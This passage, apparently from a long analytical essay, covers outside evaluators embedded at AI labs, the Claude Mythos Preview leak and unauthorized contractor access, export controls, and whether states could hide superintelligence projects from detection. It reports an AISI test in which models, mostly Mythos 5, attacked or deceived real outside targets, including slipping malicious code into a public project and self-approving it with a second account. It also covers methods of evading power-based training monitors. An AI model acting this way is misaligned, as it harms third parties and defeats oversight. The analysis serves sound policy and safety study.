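| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
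| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators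 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

These terms let an evaluator see much less than an employee can. The list of approved names is probably the most damaging limit, because OpenAI has to guess in advance who knows something useful. Before the September 11 attacks, a CIA analyst sat in a meeting with FBI agents who did not know what to ask him. An evaluator limited to that list could easily miss the engineer who noticed something odd in a log.

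Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Readers could take such a refusal as evidence that the information is damaging. If OpenAI refused to confirm half of the damaging statements but only 5% of the harmless ones, a refusal would make the odds that a statement was damaging ten times higher. OpenAI could remove this clue by refusing to confirm half of the harmless statements too, but it would look uncooperative.

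Anthropic's ban on disclosing architecture is easier to defend, since a competitor could get the idea from one sentence. METR can still test how well a finished model hides its reasoning, but it would have trouble warning about a design while the company is still planning it, when a warning would be easiest to act on. Anthropic could let one or two METR employees see planned designs under stricter terms, much as Oppenheimer sent named group leaders to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive work.

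None of OpenAI's four assessments is meant to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, thezvi points out. Unless OpenAI widens their scope, the first regular outside check of that kind may be the audit that Illinois will require in 2028.

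## Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It would not offer the model to the public, but it published a long account of what the model could do. The model's existence had already become public by then.

### The draft in the unsecured store

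*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune* on 26 March, reported that a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos was in a publicly searchable data store. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the material separately. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Most seemed to be discarded images, but there were also plans for a retreat for European chief executives.

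Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the software behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. A compartment does the opposite, keeping information private unless someone grants access. With a public default, staff who remembered to mark private files 99 times in 100 would still expose 30 out of 3,000. Anthropic closed the file store after *Fortune* told it about the problem, and blamed "human error".

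According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which belonged to a new tier above Opus, until then its most powerful line. The model was expensive to run, and Anthropic planned to offer it first to people who defend computer systems. The company believed the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft revealed that the model existed and some of what it could do, but not its weights or the methods behind it.

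The files also mentioned a model called Capybara. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post that differed only in the name. Whoever replaced "Mythos" with "Capybara" had missed the subtitle, so a reader could infer that both names meant the same model. The draft stated the rest outright. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change". The confirmation probably revealed little, since reporters already had the files and the launch was less than two weeks away.

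### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with a programme for using it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful about who used them, so the owners of the most important software should have a chance to repair it first. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use.

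This was a need-to-know rule for using a model. It gave access to those with a need, such as a company that has to search the operating system it maintains for flaws, rather than to any curious programmer. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that the software's owners had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a detailed report on the model's behaviour and test results, came out the same day, although hardly any of its readers could use the model.

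For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a longer text, in this case a description of the flaw. Changing a single letter of the text changes the code completely, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the code. Once the owner has repaired the flaw, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can compute its hash to confirm that the company wrote it in April. If the description is too predictable, an attacker could compute the hashes of thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. Adding a long string of random characters to the description before computing the hash prevents this.

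The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided better evidence of the model's abilities than a hash, which proves only that Anthropic had written something down. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises in single skills. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

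Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker does not have to succeed every time. If each independent attempt had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

But a real company might notice the first failure. AISI's network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the equipment.

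### The group that guessed where the model was

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate other Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026) says the group worked out where the model was likely to be from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones, with help from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

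Finding the model took inference, based partly on stolen data, but using it was a misuse of access. The German factories could have protected their production figures by using serial numbers that followed no pattern, and Anthropic could have chosen the model's address the same way. But a hard-to-guess address protects a model much less than checking whether each user is allowed in. If the system had refused the contractor, guessing the address correctly would have been almost useless.

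Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed the model through one of its vendors' systems. It said it had no evidence that the access went any further, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in a risk report on 14 August, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and had then used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes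 of learning about it. It found that nobody had taken the weights, reached customers' data or broken into its core networks.

This is almost certainly the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the vendors and the two-week period all match. If so, the contractors did more than use access that someone had left open. Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the access for two weeks, which makes the 90 minutes less reassuring.

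David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people had access and each had the illustrative 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in within a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 95%, but the chance of one on the first day would be less than 1%. The group got in so quickly because it already had a route through a vendor. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

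Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners carefully, but its outside vendors were a much larger gap in its vetting. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through these vendors, a group many times larger than the partners, exchanged some 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off. Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors and knew very little about these workers. Most presumably could not reach Mythos Preview, but Anthropic conceded that a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

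Lindner also argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China must have done so already. That is possible, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that Anthropic does not claim its protection of model weights would stop a sophisticated state attacker. But the group's success does not show that anyone else got in. A spy with the same access could also only have queried the model until someone noticed, whereas a spy who copied the weights could run it indefinitely.

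The group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to Tech Brew (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account. Because its access was unauthorized, the group had a reason to describe its use as harmless. In a September report on hackers' use of its models, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos in its cases from December 2025 to August 2026. This supports the group's account, though it covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

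### Limits by nationality and by customer

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists two main conditions for joining. A new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and a successful attack on its software had to be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

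Two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, followed later that month and share the same weights. Mythos 5 was for invited users, while Fable 5 was meant for the public and had stricter filters. When these filters detect work on computer attacks, an older public model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The US government then issued an export control directive, which, as Anthropic announced, suspended all access to both models. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in California. An online service that has never checked its users' citizenship cannot quickly separate Americans from foreigners, so even a limit based on nationality may force it to cut everyone off.

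Tests run after the order suggest that the skills of models such as Mythos 5 were dangerous enough to justify some control. In late July, AISI ran one test 122 times on several models, giving them internet access and removing their usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model attacked or tried to deceive real targets outside the test, according to ai.rud.is. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious action, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change.

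The case for suspending Fable 5 was weaker. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on computer attacks, because the filters passed such requests to that model. The public could already use Opus 4.8, so the suspension took away a lot of ordinary usefulness and little ability to attack. The best argument for the suspension is that only the filters kept Fable 5 users from the skills of Mythos 5, so anyone who learned a way around them would have the stronger model.

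Nationality is also a poor test of who is dangerous. A citizenship check would have stopped the contractors in April only if they were foreign, and it would have excluded a hospital or water company abroad that Anthropic had just admitted as a partner. Such a check might still make sense against a foreign government, which can order its citizens to hand over what they learn, but that government could also recruit an American or rent someone else's account.

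By mid-August, ai.rud.is was describing Fable 5 as a product with its own filters and Mythos 5 as available by invitation, so the suspension lasted about two months at most.

Approving customers one at a time fits the danger better, because a reviewer can ask what an organisation does and how it protects its accounts. But Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need advanced models to defend themselves. If 300,000 applied and each application took one working day to check, 200 reviewers working 250 days a year would need six years. If the government did the checking, it would have to hire many more people or approve whole categories of customers at once, which would let in more customers who should have been refused.

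Anthropic has itself moved towards granting access by category. On 6 October it announced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. The original Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

### Models tested under false names

Anthropic told the public what Mythos Preview was but would not let them use it. Other developers have let anyone try a model without saying who made it. This gives the developer fairer feedback, since people may rate an answer differently if they know it comes from a famous company. Thousands of users also enjoy working out who made the model.

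In April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Two others with similar names followed. Many users correctly guessed that OpenAI had made them. On 13 May OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and confirmed that it had been testing a version of the model as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

The first model claimed to come from OpenAI, but this was weak evidence, because other companies' models have learned from text written by ChatGPT and sometimes make the same claim. Its handling of certain rare strings of characters was better evidence. A model reads text in chunks called tokens, and each developer divides text into tokens differently. The mystery model mishandled the same strings as OpenAI's earlier models. Suppose that 90% of OpenAI's models and 50% of other developers' models would claim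 to be from OpenAI, while 90% of OpenAI's and 5% of the others would mishandle those strings. The claim would then multiply the odds that OpenAI was the developer by 1.8, while the mishandling would multiply them by 18. OpenAI's Sam Altman also dropped an obvious hint when he posted that he had "a soft spot for gpt2".

In March 2026, a model called "Hunter Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and a lot of developers wrongly thought it was DeepSeek's next major model. It was very large and could take in about a million tokens at once, and its replies described it as a Chinese model whose training data ended in May 2025, as DeepSeek's did. About a week later Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for its phones, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

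These clues pointed to a Chinese developer much more clearly than to DeepSeek in particular. If a user first thought there was a 30% chance that DeepSeek had made the model, and the clues were twice as likely for DeepSeek as for the other candidates, the probability would rise to only 46%. Developers were also eager for a new DeepSeek model, which probably made their initial estimates too high. The leader of Xiaomi's team had worked at DeepSeek, so some resemblance between the two companies' models would not have been surprising.

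Giving Mythos Preview a false name would not have reduced the danger, because the danger lies in what people could do with the model, and an attacker can use a tool without knowing who made it.

### What defenders and rivals gained

Defenders benefited mostly from using the model rather than from its announcement. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic could in principle have arranged this work without announcing the model.

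Anthropic wrote in June that the delays now came from checking flaws, reporting them and getting people to install the repairs, rather than from finding them. If software owners could repair 500 flaws a week, 10,000 would take 20 weeks, even if nobody found any more. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. That head start might be enough for the partners, but not for a small company that installs updates once a year.

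The best argument for announcing the model is that the small company, which could not use Mythos Preview, could still learn that attacks were about to become cheaper and bring its updates forward. Keeping 50 organisations quiet would also have been very difficult, especially after the draft had leaked.

Rivals learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, much as the Livermore physicists had learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Anthropic also wrote that the model's skill at attacks came from its general ability to reason and write code. A rival could conclude from this that it needed no special technique.

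OpenAI does not seem to have needed the hint. In February it had already classified one of its models as highly capable at computer attacks, and it released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview, far too soon to have developed it from nothing. In May AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first result. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, and also completed the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

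Less advanced developers may have learned more from the announcement. A company that already thought such a model was 80% likely to be feasible would hardly change its plans, but one that had thought it only 10% likely might start a new project. If Anthropic had been several years ahead of everyone else, the announcement would have revealed much more.

Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have helped rivals in another way, because they could have trained their own models on its answers. Anthropic considers about 10,000 exchanges enough for a successful copying attempt if they noticeably improve the rival's model at coding, computer attacks or biology. Rivals cannot use published test scores this way, so withholding the model kept valuable training data from them even after Anthropic had described what it could do.

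Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor, but a company does gain customers and prestige by announcing that its product is too powerful to sell. AISI's tests are good evidence that Anthropic did not make the danger up, though they do not show that every claim in the announcement was fair. Announcing the model probably helped defenders more than rivals, mainly because the leading rival was close behind.

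Anthropic has since disclosed another model more quietly, in its August risk report. The company has no plans to release this system, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, with a wide margin of error. Rivals can learn almost nothing from that figure, but a hospital's security staff can't use it to work out what to prepare for either.

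## Whether a state could hide an advanced AI project

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 voluntarily, but a government might want to keep a far more powerful system secret from everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a well-known proposal for avoiding a war over AI, assumes that such secrecy would fail. It argues that if one country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project because they would expect that country to dominate them or lose control of the AI. Knowing this, no country would try to build it. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a model's training to firing missiles at data centres.

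### What rivals would have to see

For the threat to work, a rival must learn that the project exists, recognise it as a bid for superintelligence and not just a bigger chatbot, do so while there is still time to act, and know which computers or buildings to attack. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the rival would be in a position to stop the project only 41% of the time. Deterrence also requires the project's leaders to believe that rivals can see it, because leaders who think they have hidden a project have little reason to give it up.

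Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be fairly easy. They write that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A country could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that no country has to rely on spying alone. AI programs might eventually inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival had broken the rules.

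Jason Ross Arnold is less optimistic in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He mainly objects that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre could be serving customers or training something dangerous, and a photograph can't show which. Progress could also come in sudden jumps, or from many laboratories at once, and a rival might mistake monitoring for an attempt to steal the technology.

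Arnold gives the example of R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less hardware than American companies used for their best models. Senior American officials said they were surprised, even though DeepSeek had not been trying to hide what R1 could do.

False alarms are also dangerous. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Suppose a country watches 50 large foreign AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance, and its analysts have a 90% chance of flagging that one and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. On average they would flag 0.9 real bids and 2.45 harmless projects, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

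Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility could provoke a premature attack, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. They think MAIM would reduce it, because countries would discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and would begin with mild measures. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years.

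Abandoning Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would not make rivals any easier to observe. But a government prepared to sabotage a project on suspicion can do more harm if it is wrong than one prepared only to protest. Both countries could recover from a cyberattack that mistakenly delayed a harmless training run by a month, but probably not from a missile strike. Evidence this ambiguous could hardly justify such a strike.

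Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reviews the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. He gives a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay the American work by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The numbers are his personal judgements, and they cover much more than whether China would notice the American project.

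Delaney also points out that people who favour MAIM may not want American companies to adopt the strongest possible security, since rivals could then see less. This could conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping model weights away from terrorists, because a company whose secrets are open to Chinese spies may be open to others too.

### Chips, electricity and buildings

Chip purchases set a rough limit on the size of a hidden project. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so sales of the chips are relatively easy to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips, or 5% of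 the total, unaccounted for. Those chips could in theory all be in one secret site, but they are more likely to be scattered among small companies.

A chip count shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it uses the chips for. Foreign sales records will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

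Electricity use also reveals a site's size. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night. This steady use distinguishes it from most offices, which use much less power at night, but not from smelters, chemical plants or cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. A foreign government would also need to get the electricity company's records.

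Close measurement of a known site can reveal more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that, after a day, the best evasion method found had escaped detection in about one training run in seven, and that it required 93% more computing to get the same result. The chance of escaping for a week is much higher than the roughly one in 800,000 that independent daily tests would imply, because a method that works one day will probably work the next. This technique would be useful for checking a declared data centre, but it would not find one that nobody knew about.

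Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A 10,000-chip site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that is very unusual for a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his test but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site looks like what a hospital or hotel might have.

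Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and construction data to estimate each site's power, cost and owner, according to TechSpot. It estimates that Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio has cost $18 billion to build so far. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch warns that the real cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on how fast the fans run, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch also expects to miss some obscure sites, and says that sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

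The sites Epoch had identified held 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Its method probably works best in countries where companies must apply for permits and like to announce their investments. A secret military site would leave fewer documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with an agreement.

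Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them. If a state is hiding its work, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They give no overall probability of detection. The 10,000 figure rests mainly on a single analysis by Clymer, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better than researchers who use public images.

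### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose an analyst estimates from a satellite image that a site draws 130 MW. That is enough for about 100,000 H100s, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). To estimate how many operations the site's largest training run used, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by the share of them used for the run, the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The share of chips used, the fraction of peak speed achieved, and the length of the run are assumptions.

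| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the site | 65 MW | 130 MW | 260 MW |
| Chips, counted as H100s | 50,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of chips used for the run | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| Total operations | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The power figures allow for Epoch being wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The high case also assumes newer chips that do twice as much work per watt. The calculation for the middle case is 100,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 10.4 million seconds, or about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

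The high estimate is about 130 times the low one. The realistic range is narrower, because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But measuring the site's power perfectly would reduce the range only by a factor of four. The remaining factor of 32 comes from the type of chips and how people use them, which satellite images cannot show.

This uncertainty matters for treaties. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. Even in the low case, a training run at this site would break the two lower limits, but the analyst could not tell whether it had exceeded 10²⁷.

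The highest limit would still be easier to enforce. With the middle assumptions, 10,000 H100s working together would take about nine years to do 10²⁷ operations, so breaking that limit in a reasonable time would require a much larger site. The same 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than four days.

Better algorithms make a high limit less useful over time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations today, and researchers halve the requirement every year. After five years it would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵, which 10,000 H100s could do in under four months. A project that now needs an enormous site would then fit in a site that satellites can barely detect, and photographs of the building would not reveal the better algorithms.

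### Researchers who move or go quiet

Hiring can reveal a project before it has a building. A state that recruits hundreds of AI researchers along with specialists in power and cooling is probably planning something large. But a rival can't tell from the hiring whether the researchers' ideas work, and a small team with one very good idea might hardly need to recruit at all.

Small teams are also less likely to leak, because fewer people know the secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that more important secrets are more likely to leak. If AI systems take over much of the research, even an ambitious project might need few people who understand it.

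Researchers who stop publishing are another possible sign, as the missing fission papers were for Flerov. This sign is weaker for AI because companies already keep many of their methods secret. Suppose 5% of the researchers who leave a country's universities join a secret state project and the rest join companies. Suppose also that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second stop publishing. Learning that one of these researchers has stopped publishing then raises the probability that she joined the state project only from 5% to about 10%. The evidence would be much stronger if a dozen specialists in the same subject stopped publishing in the same month and no company had hired them. Their subject would also suggest what the project was trying to do, though not whether it had succeeded.

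A person inside the project can reveal its model's capabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews as highly feasible sources that countries could use within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check that countries are obeying limits on research, puts methods for finding covert projects in a separate group. Human sources can lie or exaggerate, so a government would want to compare what they say with the physical evidence.

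### A government-run project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that its desert compound would be "easily observed by satellite" and vulnerable to attack. They also expect many of the top researchers it needed to be Chinese nationals. A strict access list would exclude many of these researchers, while a looser one would make it easier for China to place or recruit a spy.

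*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses how such a project might work, including who would own it, how to vet its staff and how to protect it from espionage. The published version has redactions. According to a note, their lengths are random, presumably so that readers can't guess a missing name from the size of the gap.

Compartments could hide the project's methods and results much better than they could hide its buildings. This may be the worst combination for MAIM, because a rival would know that the project was large but not how far it had got, and might attack for fear that it was far advanced. Outsiders can at least try a company's latest public model, but a secret project would give them no such evidence of its progress. The project might also lose some of what companies learn from their customers.

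### Classifying private research

The US government can already classify research that it owns or controls, so it could keep much of a state-run project's work secret without a new law. Stopping private researchers from publishing would be harder. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to authorise this, and suggests the Atomic Energy Act, the source of the "born secret" rule, as a model. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, like the injunction against *The Progressive*, and courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

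Most AI research would probably not meet that test. A paper on training models more cheaply might contribute to a disaster, but only years later and after many other people had built on it. A stronger case would be a paper explaining how to remove the safeguards from a dangerous model that was already public.

Courts have also treated some software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal district court sided with him. The ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers algorithms but not model weights. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop its researchers from explaining how they built it.

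The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for restricting research. The Americans withheld a finding about carbon, and German physicists, who did not see it, made a mistake when they tested carbon themselves. The Germans relied on heavy water for the rest of the war and could never get enough of it. Mark and Scher quote Quist's view that the German programme might have gone very differently if its physicists had seen the American result.

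But the Americans were lucky that the Germans got the measurement wrong. AI researchers in many countries can test the same idea, often within weeks, and an American law could not stop most of them from publishing. Classification might delay a rival by some months, which could still be useful if the secret was a method for building something dangerous. Classification would also keep the finding from outside safety researchers.

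### What the United States and China have agreed to share

Any agreement to limit AI would have to leave each country enough time to respond if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The paper argues that the time to respond shrinks, and that the agreement would hold only while some remained. For example, if inspectors need 12 months to find a hidden site and the site needs 18 months to produce a decisive lead, the other country has six months to respond, but it has none if better chips and algorithms cut the 18 months to 12.

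The talks between the two governments have not gone nearly this far. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to meet again by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout, not "super intelligence".

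On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that the United States had not published its own summary as of 20 November.

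These statements do not commit either country to count its chips, open its data centres to inspectors or tell the other about an unreleased model. Neither government has promised to share test results, but sharing test methods would help a little, because each would better understand what the other meant by a dangerous capability.

The incident channel could prevent some misunderstandings. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could quickly explain that it was not a deliberate attack. Beijing could more easily judge whether to believe this if it already knew that the model existed. A government whose secret model had escaped would have to reveal the project to give the warning, so it might say nothing and hope that nobody traced the attack.
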